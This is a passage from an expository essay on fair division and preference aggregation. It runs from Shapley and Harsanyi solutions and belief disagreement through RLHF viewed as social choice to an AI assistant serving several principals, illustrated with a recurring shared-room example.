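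Harsanyi had proposed another solution for games of this kind, publishing its main form in 1963. It gives each coalition a dividend, which its members share equally, and each person receives the sum of their shares. In the original bicycle business, the three pairs pay out €80, €60 and €20, for a total of €160. The whole group has only €100, so its dividend is −€60, or −€20 each. Mara gets 40 + 30 − 20 = €50, Tom gets 40 + 10 − 20 = €30 and Lena gets 30 + 10 − 20 = €20. These amounts are again the Shapley value.

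The two methods can differ when utility isn't transferable, because Harsanyi requires each coalition's dividends to come from what that coalition can achieve. Hart (1994) explains in *The Harsanyi Value* that the solution must give people equal weighted dividends from each coalition and achieve the largest weighted sum of utilities possible for the whole group.

In Roth's example with equal weights, Mara and Tom can get 50 each on their own. But an agreement between Mara and Lena gives Mara at most 10, so Lena's dividend from it is also 10, and the same goes for Tom and Lena. These dividends add up to 60 each for Mara and Tom and 20 for Lena. The total is 40 too high, so the whole group's dividend takes 13.3 from each of them, and the result is about (46.7, 46.7, 6.7).

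That is close to what Roth expected. Hart wrote in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets* (1985) that the difficulties "disappear" under Harsanyi's solution. But Roth had criticized that solution too, and someone who insists on exactly (50, 50, 0) can still object to Lena's 6.7. Harsanyi replied in his 1980 *Comments on Roth's Paper* that cooperative solutions in general run into such trouble, and he recommended modelling the bargaining itself, with its offers and replies. Roth and Aumann each wrote again in 1986, and Hart wrote in his 1990 survey that the truth is "somewhere in between".

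### Whether a fair choice should reward coalition power

A group whose members are free to leave has a practical reason to consider what coalitions can do. A fair division of the bicycle money helps nobody if Mara and Tom respond by starting their own business. There is also a moral reason, because many people think that contributions deserve a reward, and Mara brings in much more than Lena. McLean (2002) writes that the solutions for games without transferable utility rest on varying notions of "fair division".

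But a coalition's power may have nothing to do with what its members deserve. If Mara and Tom could build the workshop without Lena, Shapley's method would give her nothing, just as Nash's rule did. The rule that someone who adds nothing gets nothing is also harsh if Lena can't work because she is ill. Aumann says he deliberately avoids the word "fair" and calls the value a reasonable compromise given the players' alternatives. Kalai points out in *Games in Coalitional Form* that the same question of how to divide a payoff can be technical for an accountant and a matter of social justice for a society.

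It seems right to distinguish between withdrawing one's own contribution and taking over something that belongs to everyone. Mara and Tom may repair bicycles without Lena and rent a bench with their own money. They have no similar right to take over a room that all three are entitled to use, so a landlord who can enforce her decision has no reason to give them extra weight for outnumbering Lena.

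Even when coalitions are free to leave, the group can treat their power as a limit and choose among the remaining divisions on other grounds. In the original bicycle business, both (40, 40, 20) and the Shapley value of (50, 30, 20) are in the core. Someone who cares about equality can choose (40, 40, 20), the most equal division that no pair can beat, while someone who wants to reward contributions will prefer the Shapley value.

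This compromise isn't available when every pair can earn €80, because no division is then safe. The three would do better to sign a binding contract for an equal split, which gives each of them €33. If chance decides which pair forms, and the pair shares its earnings equally, each person has a two-thirds chance of €40, or about €27 on average. They need to sign before any two of them make a deal, because after that the pair would earn less under the equal split.

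## Agreement that rests on different beliefs

Mara, Tom and Lena have so far agreed on the probabilities in every lottery they have faced. Harsanyi's theorem depends on this agreement, but people often want the same thing because they expect different things to happen.

Suppose Mara is 80% sure that the council will approve a new tram line this year, and Lena is 80% sure that it won't. They consider a bet. The winner would gain 1 unit of utility and the loser would lose 2, on scales that we take to be comparable. (They stake equal sums, but losing the money hurts more than winning it helps.) Each of them expects

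0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.4

so both want to bet, and by the Pareto criterion the bet is an improvement. Yet the total changes by 1 − 2 = −1 whatever the council decides.

### Spurious unanimity

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, a paper written in 1997, Mongin (2015) uses the term spurious unanimity for cases where people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In his main example, everyone in a small, poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour, and an international organisation will pay for it if everyone agrees. One group expects the bridge to bring in a great many foreign goods and ideas, which it hopes will end the old way of life. The other group loves the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience.

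Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to build. A preference supports a decision only through the reasons behind it, and here those reasons conflict. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the organisation has to find that out some other way.

People can agree on procedures for equally poor reasons. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes supporters and opponents of an amendment who all favour a two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two thirds of the voters agree with it.

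Mongin thinks spurious unanimity can arise even when everyone knows what will happen. Suppose the bridge is certain both to destroy the old way of life and to make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the first effect and tolerates the second, while the other wants the second and tolerates the first, so both support the bridge. Mongin would disregard this agreement too. That is harder to accept, because nobody has made a mistake or will be disappointed. Mara and Tom, for example, may want a workshop for different reasons, and the landlord can still give them both what they want.

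### Why a group can't respect every agreement

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, showed that differing beliefs also cause a logical problem. Suppose the group, like each of its members, maximises expected utility using a single set of probabilities. If it also respects every unanimous preference under uncertainty, it generally has to adopt one member's beliefs or one member's utilities.

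Mara puts the probability that the council approves the tram line at 0.8, so she is indifferent between a gift worth 1 to her if it does and a gift worth 4 if it doesn't, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. Neither gift affects Lena, so she is indifferent too, and the group must be as well. If the group gives Mara's utility any weight, and q is its own probability of approval, then q × 1 = (1 − q) × 4, so q must be 0.8. Lena puts the probability at 0.2, so the same argument with gifts to her shows that q must be 0.2 if her utility has any weight. The group can't hold both probabilities, so it has to give one woman's utility no weight.

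The weak Pareto principle applies only when everyone strictly prefers one option to another. Under it, the group can ignore some members' preferences, and the result is a form of dictatorship. The strong Pareto principle doesn't allow the group to ignore anyone, so no consistent rule exists.

The argument requires that people differ in both beliefs and utilities, and that one person's utility can change without changing the other's. If Mara and Lena had the same beliefs, the group could add up their weighted utilities, as Harsanyi proposed. If they had the same utilities, the group could average their probabilities, and its expected utility would then be an average of theirs.

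Allowing vaguer beliefs doesn't necessarily avoid the impossibility. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers people who find some probability estimates more plausible than others and leave some options unranked. The impossibility still holds for a broad class of such preferences, even if the group is also allowed to leave options unranked.

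According to Mongin, most writers respond by giving up the Pareto principle under uncertainty and keeping expected utility theory for the group. One school applies the principle only to final outcomes, once the uncertainty is resolved. The landlord would then combine her tenants' utilities and use her own probability for the tram line. This avoids the contradiction but doesn't tell her which probability to use. It also assumes that some outcomes are final, although an approved tram line would create many further uncertainties.

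### Respecting agreement where probabilities are shared

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, keep part of the Pareto principle. They describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to dying, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, the duel is worth 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 to each of them, so both prefer to fight, but they would not both prefer it if they had similar beliefs.

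Their restricted condition applies only to options whose possible results have probabilities that everybody agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that this holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant, and its probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities. (Ruling out negative weights takes further conditions.)

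The first half is Harsanyi's theorem again. The condition also constrains the group's beliefs, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose everyone gives some event a 50% chance, and so is indifferent between getting a prize if it happens and getting the same prize if it doesn't. The condition requires the group to be indifferent too, so the group must also give the event a 50% chance. Gilboa and colleagues derive the averaging rule from this fact.

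The weights on people's forecasts are separate from the weights on their utilities. The landlord could give Mara's forecasts three times the weight of Lena's, which would make the landlord's own probability of approval 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%, and still count the two women's utilities equally. She would then reject the bet, whatever probability she assigned to approval.

Averaging can go wrong when people know different things. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the restricted condition can force the group to follow a preference that all its members would drop if they pooled their information. For example, suppose the heating has failed because exactly one part is broken, and the pump, the valve and the thermostat are equally likely at first. Mara tests the pump, Lena tests the valve, and each finds that the part she tested works. Neither knows of the other's test, so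 each now gives the thermostat a 50% chance of being the broken part.

Replacing the thermostat would be worth 1 to each of them if it is the broken part and −2 if it isn't. Both expect −0.5, so they decline, and a group that averages their probabilities declines too. But the two tests together prove that the thermostat is broken. A landlord who knew their probabilities could have worked this out, because Mara rules out the pump and Lena rules out the valve.

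Mongin gives an example in which nobody's probabilities are zero. Suppose an urn holds nine black balls for every white one. Mara and Lena each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then reports how likely she thinks it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, counting zero as even. Someone who has drawn a white ball says 10%, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both women report 10%, the landlord should infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. If she averaged their probabilities instead, she would get 10%.

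If Mara and Lena told each other their answers, both would correct themselves. So the landlord should get people to share what they know before she averages anything, and use the average only for disagreements that remain.

Some disagreements persist because people have no exact probabilities to share. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) deals with people who each hold a set of probabilities. In 2016, Eric Danan and co-authors required every probability in the group's set to be a weighted average of probabilities taken one from each member's set. If Mara and Lena both think that a probability could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, this requirement would let the group settle on exactly 50%. The newer paper adds that, for every way of taking one probability from each member's set, the group's set must contain a weighted average of them. Since both women allow for 20%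 and 80%, the group must keep those possibilities open too.

### Telling a bet from a useful trade

Often we only need to judge whether one proposed trade is an improvement, not rank every option for the group. Requiring the people involved to agree on probabilities would then rule out too many trades. Suppose an inventor gives her new company a 90% chance of making $10 million and a 10% chance of losing the $1 million needed to start it. She won't risk her own money. An investor puts the chance of success at only 30%, but agrees to provide the $1 million in return for half the profit. He expects 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. They disagree about the company's chances, but the deal doesn't depend on that disagreement, because it would suit both of them at any shared probability of success above one sixth.

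Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, use this example to introduce a two-part test. Everyone affected by a change must prefer it given their own beliefs. There must also be a single belief under which they would all prefer it, though none of them needs to hold that belief.

The tram bet fails the second part because no single probability of approval would let both women expect to gain. If both thought approval had probability p, Mara would expect p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is positive only if p is above two thirds. Lena would expect (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p, which is positive only if p is below one third. Unlike the total of −1, this result doesn't depend on comparing their utilities.

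A bet also fails the test if it only moves money between people whose incomes were certain beforehand and who don't enjoy risk. Under a shared belief, one person's average winnings have to come from someone else's average losses.

A regulator could apply the test without knowing what anyone believes, using only the trade's possible outcomes and each party's utility for them. But the test's result depends on which possibilities are listed. Suppose Mara and Lena add a clause that if it snows on 1 July, the bet is cancelled and an aunt gives each of them 1 unit of utility instead. Both are certain that it won't snow, so the clause doesn't make the bet more or less attractive to either of them. But both would gain if they were certain of snow, so the bet now passes the test.

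Gilboa and colleagues recognise this difficulty and conclude that we must choose the list of possibilities carefully. They still allow beliefs that nobody holds, because when two people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and both may be wrong even about what they agree on.

*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter criterion, under which everyone must prefer the change whichever person's beliefs are used to evaluate it. The inventor's deal passes, since the investor gains whether the chance of success is 90% or 30%. The tram bet fails with or without the aunt, because Lena would lose 1.4 on average if Mara's beliefs were right. The criterion removes the loophole, but a regulator would have to find out what everyone believes, and traders might have reason to lie.

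Both tests may also be too strict for people who don't think in exact probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that requiring a single shared probability might be too narrow for such people.

### Whether overriding a bet is paternalistic

Mara and Lena are adults who know they disagree. We let people spend money on things we would never buy, so arguably we should also let them act on forecasts we wouldn't make.

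The usual reply is that beliefs can be mistaken but tastes can't. If Mara trades a banana for Lena's apple because she prefers apples, nobody can show that she was wrong. If they bet on the tram line, one of them will lose, and both know this when they make the bet. We also ask experts what is likely to happen, but not what we ought to like.

This shows that their agreement doesn't make the bet an improvement, but not that the landlord should stop them. The 2004 paper concludes that society shouldn't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify a duel, but leaves open whether society should forbid one. The case for interfering is strongest when people bet with someone else's money. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler would find it troubling if a pension fund defended poor returns by saying that it had been more optimistic than the market, since the fund's members never chose that belief.

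The landlord should also check that she has the utilities right. If the excitement of betting adds 0.6 to both Mara's and Lena's utility, the winner gains 1.6 and the loser loses only 1.4. At a shared probability of 50%, each would expect to gain 0.1, so the bet passes the no-betting test and also raises total utility.

### A machine that settles the bet

The repairs so far have all weakened the Pareto principle. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the principle and asks what it requires of a machine that two people with different utilities and beliefs build to act for them over time. Before the machine observes anything, they choose its whole policy, meaning what it will do after each possible observation.

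A policy is efficient if it maximises

w₁ × E₁(U₁) + w₂ × E₂(U₂)

for some weights w₁ and w₂, where each person's expected utility uses that person's own probabilities. (If one weight is zero, ties may need further checking.) What the machine does after an observation matters to a person's expectation only in proportion to how likely that person thought the observation was. So after an observation o, an efficient machine acts as if the weights were

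w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o)

After each observation, the machine shifts priority towards whoever predicted it better. If Mara and Lena start with equal weights and the council approves the tram line, to which Mara gave 80% and Lena 20%, the weights become 4 to 1. A second observation with the same odds would make them 16 to 1. If Mara and Lena had agreed on the probability of every observation, the ratio would never change, and the machine would use Harsanyi's fixed weights.

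Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the result with a cake. In a version of their example, Mara and Lena each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Mara is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Lena is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. Splitting the cake gives each 20. If the machine instead gives the whole cake to Mara when it is red and to Lena when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

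Suppose the cake turns out to be red.

| Division | Mara | Lena | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Mara | 30 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Lena | 0 | 30 | 15 | 3 |

With fixed equal weights, the machine would split the cake. No other fixed weights produce the preferred policy either, because the machine gives Mara the whole cake only if she has at least two thirds of the weight, and gives Lena the whole cake only if Mara has at most one third.

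The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to Critch's machine because it evaluates Mara's prospects by Mara's beliefs and Lena's by Lena's, rather than using a single set of probabilities. But this also leads it to accept spurious agreements, such as the original tram bet. If the council approved the line, the machine would carry out the bet because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 is positive, even though the total would fall by 1.

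This makes more sense as a contract than as a standard of fairness. Critch wants to make a shared machine attractive to people, companies or states that might otherwise build competing ones, and each party will find the machine more attractive if they expect to gain from being right. He calls it a critical assumption that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They must also be able to commit to the agreement, because whoever predicted badly will want to renegotiate.

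A landlord who wants to be fair can learn from the same evidence without changing how much weight she gives each person's interests. If she began with equal confidence in Mara's and Lena's forecasts, she should trust Mara's over Lena's by 4 to 1 after the council's decision. That is a reason to listen to Mara about trams, but it doesn't change how much Lena needs the room.

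## AI systems that serve several people

Critch's machine starts from weights that its owners have agreed on. Chatbot developers usually have no such agreement. They train one model on many people's comparisons of answers, so the training procedure determines how much each person's preferences count.

### How training combines people's judgements

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training language models, developers show a person a question with two possible answers and ask which is better. They use many such people, called annotators, and then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The fit usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula for the chance that an annotator prefers answer y to answer z:

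P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If this step worked perfectly, each answer's new probability would be proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. With β = 10, a lead of 0.2 would multiply an answer's odds against its rival by about 7.

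The formula gives each answer one score, regardless of who is judging. That makes sense if annotators agree but occasionally make mistakes. If they really disagree, fitting the scores is a form of preference aggregation, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

We can identify the rule in an idealised case. Suppose the developers know exactly what share of annotators prefers each answer to each other one, and can give every answer any score they like. The fit minimises the average of −P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over randomly drawn pairs. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

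average over z of P(y ≻ z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers y to a random alternative. Once the scores are fitted, the right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer y, so the reward model ranks answers in the same order as their Borda scores.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do with the shared room, and Mara, Tom and Lena are the annotators. They always pick the use they prefer and split ties evenly. The garden room then gets the highest score, as it did in the earlier Borda count, where it beat the workshop by 11 points to 10.5. But the workshop has the larger sum of utilities in the room table, so a landlord who thought those units comparable would choose it.

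Borda scores favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This may be what we want from a compromise, though critics complain that it rewards blandness.

The scores also depend on which answers the developers compare. Suppose the chatbot suggests the garden room in three wordings that everyone finds equally good. The workshop now beats each version of the garden room by 14.5 points to 14, although nobody's preferences have changed. Language models produce many such near-copies. Ariel Procaccia and co-authors have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. This keeps the scores stable when near-copies are added, but somebody must decide how to measure resemblance.

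Other training methods use different voting rules. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first replace the annotators' labels for each pair with the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, so the workshop, which wins all five of its contests, comes first. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, without using scores. It also selects the workshop here. If the majority preferences formed the three-room cycle described earlier, it would choose each room with probability one third.

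### Choice noise as a unit of utility

Developers who know which annotator made each choice can fit separate utilities for each person and add them up. But the Bradley–Terry formula measures a person's utility in units of choice noise. A difference of 1 means that the person picks the answer with the higher utility 73% of the time.

Suppose Mara picks the workshop over the nursery 99% of the time, and Lena picks the nursery over the workshop 73% of the time. The formula gives Mara a utility difference of 4.6 and Lena one of 1, so the sum counts Mara as having more than four times as much at stake. She may, but Lena may also be tired or find the descriptions confusing. If a good night's sleep made her more consistent, her measured stake would grow. Like counting just-noticeable differences, this method uses how reliably people tell options apart as a measure of how much the options matter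 to them.

Training on pooled choices compares people differently, because it averages their choice probabilities instead of their utilities. Suppose Lena now picks the nursery over the workshop 90% of the time, while Mara and Tom each pick it 28% of the time.

| | Chance of picking the nursery | Utility difference in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | 90% | 2.20 |
| Mara | 28% | −0.94 |
| Tom | 28% | −0.94 |
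| Together | 48.7% on average | 0.31 in total |

The nursery has the larger sum of utilities, but a reward model fitted to the pooled choices scores the workshop slightly higher. If Lena's chance of choosing her preferred option rose from 90% to 99%, her utility difference would more than double, while the average chance would rise by only three percentage points. A consistent person still has more influence than an inconsistent one, but only up to a limit. Halpern and colleagues explain that one generally can't tell from pooled choices which option has the larger sum unless choice probabilities rise linearly with utility.

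Better data can help with part of this. With one comparison from each annotator, developers can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out how tastes are distributed. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. But we would still need a reason to think that a unit of choice noise, or a second of hesitation, reflects the same strength of preference for Mara as for Lena.

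### When training breaks the Pareto criterion

An answer that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda score, so the idealised reward model respects unanimous preferences. Actual reward models have to score answers that weren't in their training data, so they can't learn each answer's score separately. They calculate scores from features that many answers share.

Ge and co-authors proved in 2024 that this restriction can make the model rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less, as Halpern and colleagues report. The theorem covers scores that are a weighted sum of fixed, known features. The developers see every annotator's choice between every pair of answers and pick the feature weights that minimise a loss, which depends on the rejected answer's score minus the preferred answer's score. The loss must be lower somewhere than at equal scores, and it must be either strictly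 convex, or convex and never decreasing. Bradley–Terry training meets these conditions. For every such loss, some combination of features, answers and annotators produces this misranking.

For example, suppose 80% of annotators like long answers and 20% like short ones. Each extra paragraph is worth 1 to the first group and −1 to the second, while each worked example is worth 0.5 to everyone. Every annotator always picks the answer they prefer. The table gives utilities and scores relative to the first answer.

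| Paragraphs | Examples | Utility for the 80% | Utility for the 20% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.147 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.300 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | 1.53 |

Everyone prefers the second answer to the first, but the second gets a lower score because the best-fitting weights are 0.300 for a paragraph and −0.147 for an example. The weights come out this way because the same 80% of annotators prefer both the eleven-paragraph answer and the two-paragraph answer to the first. Judging by these percentages, ten extra paragraphs and ten examples together are no better than one extra paragraph. A model that gives each feature a constant weight fits this best with a positive weight for paragraphs and a negative weight for examples. The unanimous comparison is evidence against these weights, but it is only one of six comparisons.

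A weighted sum of these features fits each annotator's preferences perfectly, so the failure comes from using one sum for people who disagree. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to more flexible reward models. The theorem shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common, and developers often adjust the features during training as well. Still, a developer can't assume that a trained model respects the Pareto criterion just because the idealised version does.

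### How much welfare training can lose

In 2025, Gölz and co-authors asked how far a trained model can fall short of the largest possible sum of utilities, and Halpern and colleagues summarise the results. Each annotator's utility for every answer lies between 0 and 1, and an annotator prefers y to z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), with the same η for everyone. A larger η means more consistent choices. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case that fits the data. A distortion of 4 means that the best policy might have done four times as well.

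With at least three possible answers and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the worst-case distortion of Bradley–Terry training is at most of order η² and, as η grows, at least about η. If each annotator gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2 for large η. Nash learning achieves that rate.

The worst case gets worse as annotators become more consistent, because consistent choices reveal little about how strong a preference is. With η = 10, a person picks the better answer 99.75% of the time when the utility difference is 0.6 and 99.97% of the time when it is 0.8. It would take a very large number of comparisons to tell these two cases apart.

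These are worst-case rates and don't measure what any particular chatbot loses. They also depend on the assumptions that a utility of 1 means the same for everyone and that everyone is equally consistent when the same amount is at stake. If Lena is simply a more erratic judge than Mara, the sum used to measure the loss is wrong.

### Designing the effects on people first

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from each person's own preferences instead of a pool. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and write θₙ for the list of person n's weights. When a system chooses between two answers, let α be the difference between their features and t the chance that it picks the first. Compared with tossing a coin, person n then gains (t − ½) times θₙ · α, where the dot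 means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Averaged over all the questions the system will face,

ψ = average of (t − ½)α

Uₙ = θₙ · ψ

The list ψ is the system's impact. It contains everything we need to calculate each person's welfare, which is linear in ψ. The possible impacts form a convex solid with flat faces, like the tetrahedron in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each impact inside the solid corresponds to exactly one setting of a Bradley–Terry model, if we treat settings that always produce the same choices as one. Models can also come as close as we like to any impact on the surface. A designer can therefore decide what effects people should experience and then find a model that produces them.

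Suppose Mara and Lena share an AI assistant. For half the questions, the assistant can give either a detailed or a brief answer, and for the other half it can answer with or without sources. Detail is worth 2 units of utility to Mara and −1 to Lena, while sources are worth 1 to Mara and 0.5 to Lena. We assume these units are comparable between the two people.

| Rule | Chance of detail | Chance of sources | Mara | Lena | Total |
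|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100% | 100% | 0.75 | −0.125 | 0.625 |
| Largest total with nobody below a coin toss | 75% | 100% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Random dictatorship | 50% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Maximising the total leaves Lena worse off than if the assistant chose its answers at random. The second rule prevents this by guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare. This gives the same result as maximising a weighted sum in which Lena's welfare counts double, because at that weight her loss from detail exactly offsets Mara's gain. In general, a minimum adds weight only to people who would otherwise fall below it.

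Under random dictatorship, the assistant draws one person at random for each question and answers the way that person prefers. This rule is strategyproof, which means nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Under the first rule, Lena could get brief answers by claiming that detail lowers her utility by 3. Under random dictatorship, exaggerating wouldn't help her, because only the direction of her preference matters.

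Ordinary RLHF is close to this rule. If the training questions have the same mix as the questions in use, answering with the fitted model affects everyone's welfare in the same way as drawing an annotator at random for each question and copying that annotator's choice, including any mistakes. If annotators never make mistakes and each has the same chance of labelling every question, this is random dictatorship. If they do make mistakes, an annotator can gain by exaggerating. With equal numbers of choices from Mara and Lena, the model gives detailed answers 57% of the time when both choose with the noise that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. If Lena always picks the brief answer, the figure drops to 44%. The equivalence holds for a system that chooses answers with the fitted probabilities. Developers who push the model further towards high-scoring answers, as in the Borda analysis, will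 get different results.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the rules on real people's choices in four settings: who should receive a kidney, where a food charity should deliver, how a self-driving car should behave in an unavoidable crash (from the Moral Machine experiment), and which chatbot answer is better (from the Community Alignment dataset). They fitted a weighted sum of features to each person's choices. The accuracy column shows how often this sum correctly predicted choices left out of the fitting. The margin is the gap between the majority's and minority's shares of people, averaged over the questions.

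| Data | Features | Accuracy | Margin | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 5 | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 15 | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food deliveries | 7 | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 20 | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss, measured against the largest possible sum, is smaller where people agree more. In theory it has no limit, because random dictatorship can let a nearly indifferent majority override a minority with a great deal at stake, though that didn't happen in these data. Among the 2,387 people who judged chatbot answers, maximising the sum, RLHF and random dictatorship all left some people worse off than random choices would. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because accommodating a few people's preferences made everyone else worse off.

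The Moral Machine figures are the least reliable, since the fitted preferences predict choices only a little better than chance. All the totals also depend on how noisy people's choices are. The fitting method shrinks each person's weights towards zero, and shrinks them more when there are fewer answers. So someone who answered 20 questions tends to look as if they had less at stake than an equally consistent person who answered 200.

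### Averaging opinions about heart transplants

Normalising each person's preferences before adding them together prevents people who answer consistently from dominating the sum. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, did this when they asked 26 people from academic communities what a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Respondents compared pairs of overall results, such as more years of life gained against fewer deaths on the waiting list. Zilberstein and colleagues consider this better than asking which of two patients should get a heart, because people can state their goals for the system and let a computer work out how to meet them.

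Estimating each respondent's weights on six goals took about 40 questions. The estimates predicted 75.8% of answers to ten further questions, or 80% excluding answers of "too close to call". The mean weights, scaled to add up to 1, were 0.37 for life years gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.12 for the transplant rate. The other three were 0.10 for the transplant rate among biologically disadvantaged patients, 0.09 for the rate among socio-economically disadvantaged patients and 0.04 for short transport distances.

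The study scales each person's weights in two ways, so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. Both describe the same preferences, but they can lead to different averages. Suppose one respondent cares only about life years and another cares equally about life years and distance. If each person's weights add up to 1, the average gives life years 75% of the weight. If the squares add up to 1, the second respondent's weights become 0.71 and 0.71, and life years get about 71% of the total weight. The second method gives more influence to people who care about several things.

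Neither method gives extra weight to respondents who feel more strongly. This is easier to defend here than in the choice of a room, because the respondents were judging what would be good for patients, so we can treat them as advisers with an equal say. It would be harder to justify if they were the patients and had different amounts to lose.

Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to maximise the averaged utility and simulated it on records from April to December 2019. The policy achieved 95% of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. It therefore serves the averaged weights well, but the simulation did not test whether those weights are right. Averaging also hides disagreement. The weights respondents put on helping biologically disadvantaged patients had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16, so some respondents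 must have given this goal far more weight than the average.

### Whether preferences are the right input

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that it is a mistake to start from preferences, as everything so far has done. A choice may express something a person values, but it may also come from impulse, addiction or social pressure, and a preference ranking doesn't show which. Someone who scrolls through posts all evening may want friendship and be getting a poor substitute. Economists have tried to fix this by counting only well-informed preferences, or by leaving out choices made under addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that we need some view of what is good for people before we can say which choices to exclude.

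They also object that a ranking leaves out people's reasons. If one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, a record of their preferences makes this look like a difference in taste, even though each group might have arguments that could persuade the other. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick models of value", which would record what people care about and why, and separate lasting values from passing wants. They acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

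The objection is strong against systems that learn from clicks or quick comparisons. Knowing people's reasons would also help with problems that a ranking hides. It could reveal that people all support Mongin's bridge because they expect opposite results from it, or that Lena wants the nursery for a neighbour's children. But the system would still need weights. Mara may want the workshop for her craft and Lena the nursery for the children, and both values are serious, but there is only one room. Someone also has to decide what counts as a value, and may then dismiss wishes that people would defend on reflection.

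### An assistant with several principals

Suppose Mara, Tom and Lena share an AI assistant that can spend the household's money and order furniture. All three are its principals, the people on whose behalf it acts. They can tell it what they want while it works, but their instructions may conflict.

The assistant's choices also affect other people, such as the neighbour who would hear the workshop's saw. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) use "stakeholders" for everyone an AI system affects, including the general public where relevant. They think that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of a system's development, and that people should set those weights democratically, for instance through a council advised by experts. A vote on the weights itself gives each voter a weight, usually an equal one. But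 people who disagree about the room may still agree on a fair procedure, especially if they choose it before they know which decisions will come up.

For a household assistant, it helps to separate the right to give instructions from the right to have one's interests considered. The neighbour shouldn't be able to order a crib or cancel a workbench, but the assistant should still give weight to the neighbour's sleep when all three principals want a noisy workshop.

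The disagreement point is whatever the assistant does when its principals can't agree. If it obeys whoever pays for the account, and Mara pays, Lena has nothing to bargain with. If it obeys the latest instruction, everyone has a reason to keep sending new ones. Even an assistant that carries out each request as it arrives can favour one person. If Mara asks first and it buys a non-returnable workbench, the others have to negotiate with the workshop already partly built. A sensible default is therefore one that no principal can change alone and that does nothing irreversible until the others have had a chance to respond. People who could each get their own assistant may demand more than this. Critch's result shows that they may even prefer a shared assistant that gives more weight to whoever predicts better.

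The assistant can sometimes act before settling the weights. It can make changes that all three people prefer, if their preferences don't rest on conflicting beliefs and the changes don't interfere with choices that belong to one person. It can also act when every reasonable set of weights gives the same answer, as happened with the landlord's rough range for Lena.

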